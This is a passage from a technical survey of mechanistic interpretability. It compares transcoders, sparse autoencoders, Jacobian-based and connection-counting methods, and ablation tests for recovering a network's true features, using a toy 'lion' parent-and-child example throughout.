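Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model in which one can test this. They trained the five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active on each token and sets the others to zero. Every MLP output is therefore a weighted sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

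These neurons are also much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary transformer with the same loss. A language model given descriptions of the neurons could tell whether one fired on a given text 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the ordinary transformer. One neuron responds to loud noises, for example, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents, of which eight could be active at once. For each true neuron, they found the highest cosine similarity between its output vector and any decoder direction, then averaged these values across neurons. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's error was also much lower, at 0.010 of the output's variance compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

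The transcoder's lower error is surprising, since the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce. But that vector is a sum of eight vectors, and the SAE has to infer which eight from the sum alone, while the transcoder receives the input that determined which neurons fired.

The comparison may favour the transcoder because it has the same form as the layer it imitates. Both multiply an input by a matrix, keep a few of the results and add up the corresponding output vectors. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the layer suits the SAE too, because the layer's outputs are sparse sums of 8,192 vectors and the SAE has enough latents to represent all of them. They also changed how the transcoder and the SAE select their active latents, so that neither matched the layer exactly. BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per token, and Matryoshka training requires smaller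 parts of the dictionary to work on their own.

| Selection of active latents | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per token, as in the true layer | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| 4 per token | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 per token | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 on average | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 per token | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The table gives the average similarity to the true output vectors over three training runs. The transcoder scores highest in every row, so its advantage doesn't depend on matching the selection rule. This answers only part of the objection, because every transcoder in the table is still a wide layer of thresholded units followed by a weighted sum, like the layer it imitates. The MLP layers of ordinary language models are much less sparse, and the advantage could be smaller there, as it was in FLUX.

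Even the better score, a cosine of 0.709, is far from a full recovery, since it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Both methods still found real structure, because with random latents the closest of 8,192 directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.24. The scores in the table also cover only what the neurons write. What they read from $h$ is more relevant to choosing a basis for $h$, and for that the transcoder's average similarity was only 0.564. The SAE has no comparable score because it was never given the layer's input.

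### Latents that copy neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked whether transcoder latents resemble the layer's own neurons in ordinary language models, using 13 public transcoders of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Each neuron in these models multiplies two values computed from its input, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign has roughly one input direction of its own, so they count each neuron as two units. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

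Few latents meet this definition, but those that do fire often. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they make up about 7 per cent of the dictionary in the second half of the network but 53 per cent of the active latents there. In these later layers, they make up more than half of the active latents in seven of the 13 transcoders, but only 14 per cent in the transcoder for Qwen 3 1.7B.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared each transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP layer. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was about 0.3. It was just as high when they included only the neuron-like latents, but fell to about 0.05 when they included only the others. So nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the layer responds to small changes comes from latents that copy neurons.

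The same latents tend to recur between training runs. With 256,000 latents, of which 64 could be active at once, about 20,400 had a close match in a run with a different random seed, and 12,600 of these were neuron-like. Increasing the dictionary to a million latents raised the number of matches only to 22,000. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units counting each sign separately.

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the underlying layer, but their own results with JumpReLU transcoders suggest that this is too strong. These transcoders give each latent a learned threshold instead of fixing the number of active latents. In one with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred between seeds but only 13,000 were neuron-like. Most of the recurring latents must therefore represent something other than single neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski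 leave open what that is.

Some of the other latents are also useful. No single neuron at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B responded specifically to "red" when the model translated the Russian word for it. One of the active neurons also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general and a third to similar sounds such as "ted". A transcoder had latents that fired only on "red", and their directions were approximately weighted sums of a few of these neurons. Transcoders were also much better than neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses such latents as units.

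A transcoder's initialisation strongly affects which latents it learns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialised the encoder directions near those of neurons instead of at random, training reached the same loss faster. After training, 92 per cent of encoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron's direction, compared with 11 per cent after random initialisation. Two quite different dictionaries can therefore satisfy the transcoder objective about equally well.

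Copying the neurons doesn't necessarily find the right units either. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer of 8,192. Each dense neuron helped represent about 150 of the sparse neurons. A transcoder that copied the dense neurons would be stable between runs and match the dense layer's Jacobian, but it would miss the interpretable sparse neurons that the dense layer learned to imitate.

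### Absorption in transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski state in passing, while discussing related work, that feature splitting and absorption don't appear in their transcoders by default. In a separate analysis, they use "absorption" in another sense and test whether a latent fires only when its closest neuron is also active.

When a latent fired in a public transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, its closest neuron was among the 128 most active 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was active 75 per cent of the time. This is evidence that latents often respond to a subset of a neuron's activations, or to several neurons firing together.

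This score does not measure whether a general latent has gaps. Suppose a neuron responds to all words that start with L. A "lion" latent that fires only when this neuron is active would get a perfect score, whether or not the transcoder's "starts with L" latent also fires on "lion". Gaps are possible, since neuron-like latents typically fire only about a third as often as the neurons they copy. The missing cases could be weak activations below the latent's threshold, or other latents may fire on them instead.

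### A transcoder that merges three latents

A transcoder can also learn a different mechanism from the layer it imitates while making accurate predictions. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a simple case, in an informal note that he asks readers to treat as preliminary. The layer to imitate takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

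In the training data, each $x_i$ is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns almost exactly the right latents, one for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and one for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$ in each position.

Olah then made one input, $q = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, recur on 5 per cent of examples. The faithful solution needs three active latents for $q$, one for each non-zero position. The transcoder instead learned a single latent that detects $q$ and writes all three outputs. It also rotated the encoder directions of the three ordinary latents so that they no longer fire on $q$. The transcoder had therefore memorised $q$, even though the original layer computes the absolute value of each position separately and does not treat $q$ specially.

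A transcoder can memorise an input that the layer itself has not memorised only if the input recurs in the transcoder's training data and the objective rewards sparsity. There is little to gain from a latent for one particular input if that input is not repeated, and no reason to replace three active latents with one unless there is a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the repetition and the sparsity penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product.

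The simplified "lion" example meets both conditions, because every "lion" token has the same activation vector and the objective rewards sparsity.

### Jacobian matching

The memorising transcoder gives the right output at $q$ but responds incorrectly to small changes around it. Suppose its merged latent computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes the result to the first three outputs. At $q$, the Jacobians for these three positions are

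$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising $x_1$ slightly raises only $y_1$ in the layer, but it raises all three outputs in the transcoder.

Olah therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the two matrices:

$$\mu\,\lVert J_{\text{layer}}(x) - J_{\text{transcoder}}(x) \rVert_F^2,$$

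where $\mu$ sets its weight and the squared norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Computing full Jacobians for every token would be extremely expensive. It is enough to multiply both by the same random vector and compare the results, because the average squared difference over many random vectors is proportional to the penalty.

For a layer of ReLU neurons with input weights $w_i$ and output weights $v_i$, the Jacobian has a simple form:

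$$J(x) = \sum_{i \text{ active at } x} v_i\, w_i^\top.$$

This sum doesn't depend on the neurons' order or scale, and a canonical basis doesn't specify these either. The Jacobian, as a function of $x$, also contains information about which neurons are active together.

In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the latent for $q$, but the ordinary latents for its three positions remained slightly rotated. Jacobian matching differs from penalties that make Jacobians sparse, which belong with methods for counting connections.

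### The parent and its child in a transcoder

Suppose an MLP layer reads the parent and the child separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x)\,p' + \mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot x)\,c'.$$

Here $p$ and $c$ are the parent and child directions from before, and $p'$ and $c'$ are the perpendicular unit vectors that the layer writes in response. A parent-plus-child transcoder would copy this formula. A merged transcoder computes

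$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}((p - 2c) \cdot x)\,p' + \mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot x)\,(p' + c').$$

The $-2c$ puts the parent latent's input at −1 on "lion", so the latent is clearly off instead of exactly at its threshold.

Both transcoders predict the layer's output perfectly on every token in the data, but the merged one has fewer active latents. The merged version therefore scores better on the ordinary transcoder objective, just as it does on the SAE objective. Any circuit diagram based on it would be misleading. A later latent that reads $p'$ would have a fixed connection of strength 1 from the merged "lion" latent, since $(p' + c') \cdot p' = 1$, but the layer's own "lion" neuron has no such connection, because $c' \cdot p' = 0$.

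However, the Jacobians differ. A ReLU has no defined slope at its threshold, so the table uses zero there, as training software normally does.

| Tokens | Output of both | Jacobian of the layer | Jacobian of the merged transcoder | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only, $x = p$ | $p'$ | $p'p^\top$ | $p'(p - 2c)^\top$ | 4 |
| Child, $x = p + c$ | $p' + c'$ | $p'p^\top + c'c^\top$ | $(p' + c')c^\top$ | 2 |

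On child tokens, the difference is $p'(p - c)^\top$. If "starts with L" becomes slightly stronger on a "lion" token, the layer writes slightly more of $p'$, but the merged transcoder's output doesn't change. The discrepancy is larger for an input that never occurs in the data, such as the child without its parent ($x = c$), where the layer returns $c'$ and the merged transcoder returns $p' + c'$.

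No other choice of weights would let a single active latent match the layer on "lion". A single active latent has a Jacobian of rank one, so every change in the input moves the output along the same line. The layer's Jacobian on "lion" has rank two, since the layer can move its output in two independent directions. The squared difference between the two Jacobians is then at least 1.

The earlier argument that derivatives cannot distinguish two dictionaries applied only to derivatives of the later network. Jacobian matching uses the derivative of the transcoder itself, including its encoder, and compares it with that of the real layer. In effect, it asks what both would do on inputs just outside the data. If one adds small random noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to an input on which the two outputs agree, the expected squared error between them is approximately

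$$\varepsilon^2\,\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.02 on "lion". Natural variation in the strengths of the parent and the child has a similar effect, as it did for SAEs. If the data contain no such variation, we can get the missing information from the real layer, because we can run it on any input.

Jacobian matching doesn't always favour the parent-plus-child transcoder. If the layer really had one neuron that reads $p - 2c$ and another that reads $c$, its Jacobian would match the merged transcoder's, and the matching penalty would count against the parent-plus-child version. Jacobian matching can therefore distinguish the two based on the layer's mechanism rather than a general preference for unbroken parents.

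### How much Jacobian matching can decide

In practice, the penalty has to compete with sparsity, and an L1 penalty allows a compromise. The gradual path towards absorption from the SAE analysis also exists for transcoders:

$$\mathrm{TC}_\delta(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}((p - \delta c) \cdot x)\,p' + \mathrm{ReLU}(c \cdot x)\,(c' + \delta p').$$

As long as $\delta$ is below 1, both latents are active on "lion", and the Jacobian there is

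$$p'(p - \delta c)^\top + (c' + \delta p')\,c^\top = p'p^\top + c'c^\top,$$

which matches the layer exactly. At $\delta = 0.99$, the parent latent has a value of only 0.01 on "lion", so absorption is nearly complete and the Jacobian on that token is still perfect.

The only resistance comes from plain L words, where the Jacobian is off by $-\delta\,p'c^\top$. These words make up 15 per cent of tokens in the example. The part of the loss that changes with $\delta$ is then

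$$0.15\,\mu\,\delta^2 - 0.05\,\lambda\,\delta,$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/(6\mu)$. If the two penalties have equal weights, the parent latent's value on "lion" falls from 1 to about 0.83. Along this path, Jacobian matching reduces absorption but never eliminates it entirely. The slight rotation that remained in Olah's experiment could have a similar cause.

Olah describes a more general form of this problem. A transcoder can give a latent large weights and a very negative offset, so that the latent is barely active but has a large effect on the Jacobian. An L1 penalty hardly penalizes such a latent because its value is small. A penalty closer to a count of active latents reduces the incentive to do this, and Olah uses one that levels off as values grow. As with SAEs, a true count does not reward partial absorption in the "lion" example.

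Superposition sets a more basic limit on how closely a transcoder's Jacobian should match the layer's. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other features. When that feature is active, Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one strong direction for it and nine weak ones for the neurons' other features. The weak directions are side effects of how the layer stores its features, so a good transcoder should leave them out. Olah therefore wants transcoders to match the Jacobian better, but not perfectly.

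It is hard to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the transcoder can still merge latents that the layer keeps separate, and if it is too large, the transcoder has to reproduce the side effects as well, which it can do most surely by copying the neurons. The results from Shabalin and Piotrowski are ambiguous for the same reason. Latents that don't resemble neurons may match the Jacobian poorly because they are artefacts, or because each represents a feature that the layer spreads over many neurons.

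We can use a layer's Jacobian to choose between the parent-plus-child and merged transcoders if the layer's neurons are the right units. If the layer is in superposition, we first have to decide which parts of its response are mechanism and which are interference. Decomposing the weights is a more direct way to approach this question, because we then look for the mechanisms in the matrices that produce the Jacobian.

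## Counting connections between latents and their readers

One can choose the dictionary whose latents have the fewest connections to later components, instead of matching a layer's Jacobian. This applies the opening section's definition of model features, under which the right decomposition makes the graph of the whole network as simple as possible. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, compare the graph to computer code. Programmers can understand a function with five arguments, but they can hardly understand one with 32,000, even if every argument has a clear meaning.

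### Fixed and active connections

As with transcoders, a latent with value $z$ and decoder direction $d$ adds $z\,(r \cdot d)$ to the input of a reader with weights $r$. The latent and the reader have a fixed connection if $r \cdot d$ is not zero, and the connection is active on a token if the latent fires on that token.

Suppose the later layers in the "lion" example contain one reader along $p$, for "starts with L", and one along $c$, for "lion". In the parent-plus-child dictionary, each latent connects to one reader, for a total of 2 fixed connections. In the merged dictionary, the parent latent connects only to the reader along $p$, but the latent with direction $p + c$ connects to both readers, for a total of 3 fixed connections.

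The gap grows with the number of children. Suppose the parent has $n$ children with perpendicular directions, each with its own reader. The parent-plus-child dictionary has $1 + n$ fixed connections. The merged dictionary has $1 + 2n$, because every child latent must also connect to the reader along $p$. With 100 children, the totals are 101 and 201.

The two dictionaries have the same number of active connections per token. On a "lion" token, the parent-plus-child dictionary has two active latents with one connection each, and the merged dictionary has one active latent with two connections. On a plain L word, each dictionary has one active connection. So a count over the whole graph favours the parent-plus-child dictionary, but a per-token count is tied. If L0 is used to break the tie, it favours the merged dictionary.

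A whole-graph connection count must still be weighed against sparsity. Suppose each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per token and each fixed connection adds a penalty of $\mu$. If a child occurs on a share $q$ of tokens, merging reduces the sparsity penalty by $\lambda q$ on average but adds $\mu$ for the extra connection. The parent-plus-child dictionary therefore has the lower total penalty when $\mu > \lambda q$. For "lion", with $q = 0.05$, this means $\mu > 0.05\,\lambda$. A smaller $\mu$ is enough to prevent merging when the child is rarer, because merging then saves less while the penalty for the extra connection stays the same.

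In a real network, hardly any product $r \cdot d$ is exactly zero, because features in superposition are only almost perpendicular. Methods therefore add up the sizes of the connections instead of counting them, and the result depends on how they measure size. The table assumes decoder directions of length one, so the merged latent has the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt 2$ and the value $\sqrt 2$ on "lion".

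| Quantity | Parent-plus-child | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed connections | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of their sizes, $\lvert r \cdot d\rvert$ | 2 | 2.41 |
| Active connections on "lion" | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of derivatives on "lion", $\lvert r \cdot d\rvert$ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Sum of attributions on "lion", $\lvert z\,(r \cdot d)\rvert$ | 2 | 2 |

A latent's attribution is its value times the derivative, and this product is the amount the latent contributes to the reader. The dictionaries remain tied if we use attributions, but using derivatives favours merging because the merged latent has a larger value and smaller weights.

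### When the readers are latents too

These counts used readers from the network itself. Most methods instead count connections between two learned dictionaries. The readers are then the encoder directions of the next dictionary, and that dictionary can also be merged.

Suppose the residual stream carries $h$ unchanged to the next layer, where a second dictionary encodes it. If the second dictionary is merged, its encoder directions are $p - c$ and $c$, as before. The dot product of $p - c$ with $p + c$ is zero, so the merged "lion" latent in the first layer connects only to the merged "lion" latent in the second. In the last column, a connection counts as active only if the latents at both ends fire.

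| First dictionary | Second dictionary | Fixed connections | Active on "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-plus-child | Parent-plus-child | 2 | 2 |
| Merged | Parent-plus-child | 3 | 2 |
| Parent-plus-child | Merged | 3 | 1 |
| Merged | Merged | 2 | 1 |

The whole-graph count penalises only a mismatch between the layers. Two merged dictionaries have as few fixed connections as two parent-plus-child dictionaries, so L0 favours merging both. The per-token count favours merging even without L0. A connection count can therefore identify the network's features only if something else fixes the readers, such as the weights of actual neurons or of the output layer.

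### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to find a simple graph without training a dictionary. They assumed that each layer has no more features than dimensions, so a suitable change of coordinates would be enough. Their algorithm works backwards from the last layer, with two steps at each earlier layer.

The first step is a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The algorithm drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to equal variance. In the second step, it computes the Jacobian from this layer to the next layer's features on every data point and stacks these Jacobians into one tall matrix. The right singular vectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer. The algorithm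 makes them the new axes, drops those with almost no effect and scales the others by the strength of their effect.

To draw the graph, Bushnaq and colleagues used integrated gradients to measure how much each feature affects each feature in the next layer. This method averages the derivative as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. They then took the root mean square of each effect over the dataset, which gives a whole-graph measure, with one graph for all inputs. To test how sparse the graph was, they deleted the weakest connections until performance fell below a threshold.

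The method worked fairly well on small networks. With it, image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, always needed fewer connections than with PCA alone. One direction at each layer was almost solely responsible for telling animals from vehicles. When the researchers set this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent, which is good evidence that the network uses it for that distinction.

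The results were less clear for five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. The new basis always needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer, but across the MLP layer it needed fewer in only three of the five models. The new basis was better at leaving out directions that later layers don't use. Across all five models, the middle layer had about 14 such directions with PCA and 3 with the new basis.

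The method failed on GPT-2 Small. Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80 to 95 per cent of the connections in either its basis or the PCA basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and its advantage over PCA was slight and noisy. Apart from a few directions that track a token's position in the text, the features were not particularly interpretable. The researchers suspect that their assumption about the number of features was wrong for language models.

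The "lion" example shows a further problem, unrelated to superposition because its two features fit into two dimensions. Suppose the next layer outputs $p \cdot h$ and $c \cdot h$. With the token frequencies from before, the algorithm returns the principal components of the activations. One lies about 18 degrees from $p$ towards $c$, and the other is perpendicular to it. Each of the two readers has a non-zero dot product with both components, so there are 4 fixed connections, more than with either sparse dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues say they haven't proven that their basis gives the sparsest interactions, and in this example it doesn't. The method measures connections over the whole graph, but it can't be used to choose between the parent-plus-child and merged dictionaries because its two rotations produce neither.

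### Jacobian SAEs

Farnik and colleagues put the connections into the training objective and allowed more latents than dimensions. They train two SAEs together, one on the input $x$ of an MLP layer and one on its output $y$. To relate their latents, they decode the input latents, run the MLP on the result and encode its output. With $J$ as the Jacobian of this whole function, the loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \lvert J_{ij} \rvert,$$

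where each SAE keeps only its $k$ largest latents on a token.

Computing every Jacobian in full would be impractical. For a batch of 1,000 tokens and two dictionaries of 32,000 latents each, the Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But on any token, only the $k \times k$ entries that link active latents can be non-zero, and Farnik and colleagues derived a formula for these entries that needs only three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, about as long as training two ordinary SAEs separately.

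In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries. At a moderate $\lambda$, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as ordinary ones, and their latents were about equally interpretable. A larger $\lambda$ mainly damaged the output SAE.

As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the analysis on a transformer with random weights. The Jacobians were sparser in the trained model for both kinds of SAE, and the penalty also increased sparsity more there. This suggests that sparse connections reflect something the model learned, since the penalty would otherwise work about as well on the random network, but it is not evidence that the resulting dictionary is unique.

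The penalty is computed per token, so it doesn't count the separate connections that a reader of "starts with L" needs from each of a hundred merged latents, only one of which fires at a time. Farnik and colleagues mention absorption as a reason to look beyond activations, since it seems unlikely to be part of the model's actual computation. Yet in the "lion" example, their penalty is lower with absorption. The MLP layer from the previous section reads $p$ and $c$ separately and writes $p'$ and $c'$. With parent-plus-child dictionaries on both sides, the absolute entries of $J$ on "lion" sum to 2. If both dictionaries are merged, a single input latent determines a single output latent, and the sum is 1.

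### Connections that switch latents on or off

A penalty on active latents also ignores an input latent's effect on inactive output latents. To check whether derivatives predict the effects of larger changes, Farnik and colleagues lowered by 1 an input latent whose median value was 2.5. For 97.7 per cent of pairs of active latents, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent. A small derivative is therefore unlikely to hide a large effect between two latents that are already active.

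The answer is different for latents that start or stop firing. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, deleted single latents in public SAEs for Pythia models, which keep a fixed number of latents per token, and measured the effect on the SAE one layer later. In 74 to 89 per cent of cases, the deletion changed which latents the next SAE selected. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change on average. A graph built from the derivatives of the originally active latents misses all the entering ones and can't predict which ones leave.

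These were ordinary SAEs separated by a whole transformer block, so the figures need not apply to Jacobian SAEs. But the problem matters for absorption. Suppose the first dictionary is parent-plus-child and the second is merged. On "lion", the first dictionary's child latent keeps the second dictionary's parent latent inactive through the connection $(p - c) \cdot c = -1$. If we delete the child latent, $h$ becomes $p$ and the second dictionary's parent latent rises from 0 to 1. A graph of active latents therefore omits the connection that produces the gap in the parent latent.

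Li suggests adding the predicted change to the score of every latent, active or not, and repeating the selection. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this lowered the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li wrote the predicted latent values back into the model, the more accurate values were worse at predicting the change in its preference for the correct verb form. The latents that entered or left the selection changed the activations more than the model itself did. So an accurate account of how one dictionary affects the next can still predict the network's behavior poorly.

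### Selecting latents by their effect on the loss

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, use derivatives to decide which latents may fire, instead of penalising connections between them. Their method, the gradient SAE, keeps reconstruction error as the loss. On each token it computes the gradient $g$ of the model's prediction loss with respect to $h$, and it keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores

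$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\, \lvert d_i \cdot g \rvert.$$

The product $z_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$ is the latent's attribution to the loss, an estimate of how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight given to this attribution, so a latent with a small value can still fire if the predictions are sensitive to it.

Olmo and colleagues motivate this by perturbing GPT-2's activations. A perturbation's effect on the loss depended only weakly on its size but could vary by a factor of 1,000 with its direction. The gradient predicted this effect better, especially for small perturbations in later layers.

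In GPT-2 Small, gradient SAEs preserved predictions slightly better than ordinary SAEs at the same L0. With 32 active latents per token, 34 per cent of the gradient SAEs' latents were dead, compared with 43 per cent for ordinary SAEs. The clearest difference was in steering, where adding a gradient SAE latent's direction to the activations raised the probability of the tokens associated with that latent over five times as much, on average, as with an ordinary SAE. Human raters found the two kinds of latent similarly interpretable.

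The score measures a latent's effect on the loss, not its number of connections. It is computed separately for each token, and whether it favours merged or separate latents depends on the signs of their effects. Suppose that on some "lion" token $g \cdot p = 0.3$ and $g \cdot c = 0.2$. The parent and child latents then have attributions of 0.3 and 0.2, and the merged latent has 0.5, so it is more likely to be selected and takes only one of the $k$ places. If instead $g \cdot c = -0.2$, the two effects partly cancel, and the merged latent's attribution is only 0.1. It might then not be selected on a token where both separate latents would have been. The sign of the gradient can change with the next word, so this selection rule does not consistently favour either dictionary.

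The experiments also do not show less splitting. On average, each latent's direction was closer to its nearest neighbour in gradient SAEs than in the other types, which would mean more splitting by Braun and colleagues' proxy. Olmo and colleagues found that the closest neighbours tended to point in directions with a strong effect on the loss, but left open whether this makes splitting worse.

### Fixing the connections for all inputs

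*Circuit Tracing* builds attribution graphs for particular prompts. Two such graphs can each look simple while using different connections, so a single-prompt graph has the same limitation as a per-token penalty.

To compare SAEs, *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) ranks all connections between two SAEs by their root-mean-square effect over a dataset, keeps only the strongest ones for every token, and measures how much the model's predictions change. Repeating this with different numbers of connections gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means that fewer connections are enough to preserve the predictions.

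In a test on a toy transformer with 216,000 parameters, the total area over all four MLP layers was 8.5 per cent smaller with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary SAEs. The area shrank by 24.5 and 9.6 per cent in the two middle layers but grew by 14 per cent in the last. It was also much larger in relative terms in the first layer, probably because of poor tuning, but that layer's area was too small to affect the total much. Lowering a per-token penalty thus made the whole graph only a little simpler.

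Fillingham and colleagues had more success by changing the architecture. In their Staircase SAEs, the dictionary at each layer contains all latents from earlier layers plus new ones, so a feature that persists in the residual stream can keep the same latent. The area fell by about 60 per cent relative to the number of possible connections, but in absolute terms it was often larger than for ordinary SAEs because the bigger dictionaries have more possible connections. Sharing latents addresses the mismatch between layers shown in the earlier table, but a merged "lion" latent can persist across layers just as well as separate parent and child latents.

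*Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Drori, 2025) trains directly on a whole-graph count. It trains dictionaries for every layer of Pythia-70M together with a mask that contains a 0 or a 1 for each pair of latents in different layers. The mask is the same for all inputs, and a penalty pushes its entries towards zero. The original model still supplies the attention patterns, but almost everything else has to pass through the remaining connections. Drori adds two loss terms to keep the dictionaries close to the model's computation. One penalizes inaccurate predictions from the real activations, and the other penalizes disagreement between the masked and unmasked versions.

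Of these methods, this one comes closest to the count that favours the parent-plus-child dictionary. The results are preliminary. Reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew, and many latents and connections looked interpretable at a median of about 100 connections per latent. But many latents died in training, and Drori doubts that the connections are much more informative than the largest connections between ordinary SAEs.

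He also still found a pattern much like the merged dictionary's $n$ extra connections. A later latent that should depend on "animal" could instead have separate connections to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and many others. The mask penalty may have been too weak relative to the benefit of using fewer latents per token. The next layer's latents are also learned, so they could have adapted to the split ones. Drori reports a more basic objection from Bushnaq, that a network can use both the broad direction and the specific ones in different contexts. A dictionary with "animal" and a complete "elephant" direction would then count their shared part twice when both latents fire.

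Another approach is to simplify the network itself. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes further training that makes a transformer's attention much sparser. The circuits for particular tasks then have up to 100 times fewer connections between attention heads and MLP layers. The retrained network is easier to trace, and its readers actually have fewer inputs. But retraining can change which directions the readers use, so a simple graph of the new network doesn't establish which dictionary the original one used.

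## Ablation tests and measured rates of absorption

A connection count depends on which downstream readers one includes. An ablation test seems to avoid this problem because it needs no list of readers. The researcher sets one latent to zero, runs the rest of the network and records what changes. The two "lion" dictionaries also give different results under this test, although they reconstruct every activation vector identically.

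### What deleting a latent can decide

Suppose again that one later component reads $p$ and another reads $c$. On a "lion" token, $h = p + c$, so both readouts are 1. The table shows the effect of one deletion.

| Latent deleted on "lion" | What remains | "Starts with L" readout | "Lion" readout | Does this vector occur in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child (parent-plus-child) | $p$ | 1 | 0 | Yes, on other L words |
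| Parent (parent-plus-child) | $c$ | 0 | 1 | No |
| "Lion" latent (merged) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, on words without L |

Every row correctly describes how the network responds to the remaining vector. The first row shows what would happen if the word were a different word starting with L, and the third shows what would happen if it did not start with L. These results don't conflict, so they can't refute either dictionary. Choosing between them requires a further standard for what a good deletion should do.

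One possible criterion is that deleting latents should leave only vectors that occur in the data. This favours the merged dictionary, because deleting the parent latent on "lion" in the parent-plus-child dictionary leaves $c$ on its own, which never occurs. Another is that useful changes should involve few latents, but the two dictionaries tie on this. Turning "lion" into a plain L word takes one change in the parent-plus-child dictionary and two in the merged dictionary (switching off "lion" and switching on the parent). Removing the L as well takes two changes in the parent-plus-child dictionary and one in the merged dictionary.

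A third standard is selectivity, meaning that a deletion should change as few readouts as possible. Deleting the child latent changes one readout, while deleting the merged latent changes both, so selectivity favours the parent-plus-child dictionary here. If the network instead reads $p - c$ and $c$, the readouts on "lion" are 0 and 1. Deleting the child latent then leaves $p$ and changes both readouts, while deleting the merged latent changes only the second, so selectivity favours the dictionary with the merged latent. Like a connection count, selectivity picks the dictionary that fits the network only after someone has specified the readouts.

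### Effects that the network does not normally produce

A direction can also have a strong causal effect without being something the network uses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrate this with activation patching, which replaces an activation from one prompt with the activation from another. Subspace patching replaces only the component along a chosen unit direction $v$. To patch from prompt A into prompt B, one computes

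$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

If the output changes as expected, it is tempting to conclude that $v$ carries the variable that differs between the prompts.

A two-number example shows how this can go wrong. The first number is 1 or −1, depending on which of two names comes first in a sentence. Later layers read only the second number, which is 0 on every prompt. Let $h_A = (1, 0)$, $h_B = (-1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$. The formula gives $h_B' = (0, 1)$, so later layers receive a 1 that neither prompt produces. Replacing the whole vector with $h_A$ would have had no effect on later layers. The direction $v$ combines a disconnected part, which differs between prompts but has no effect, with a dormant part, which could have an effect but normally doesn't vary.

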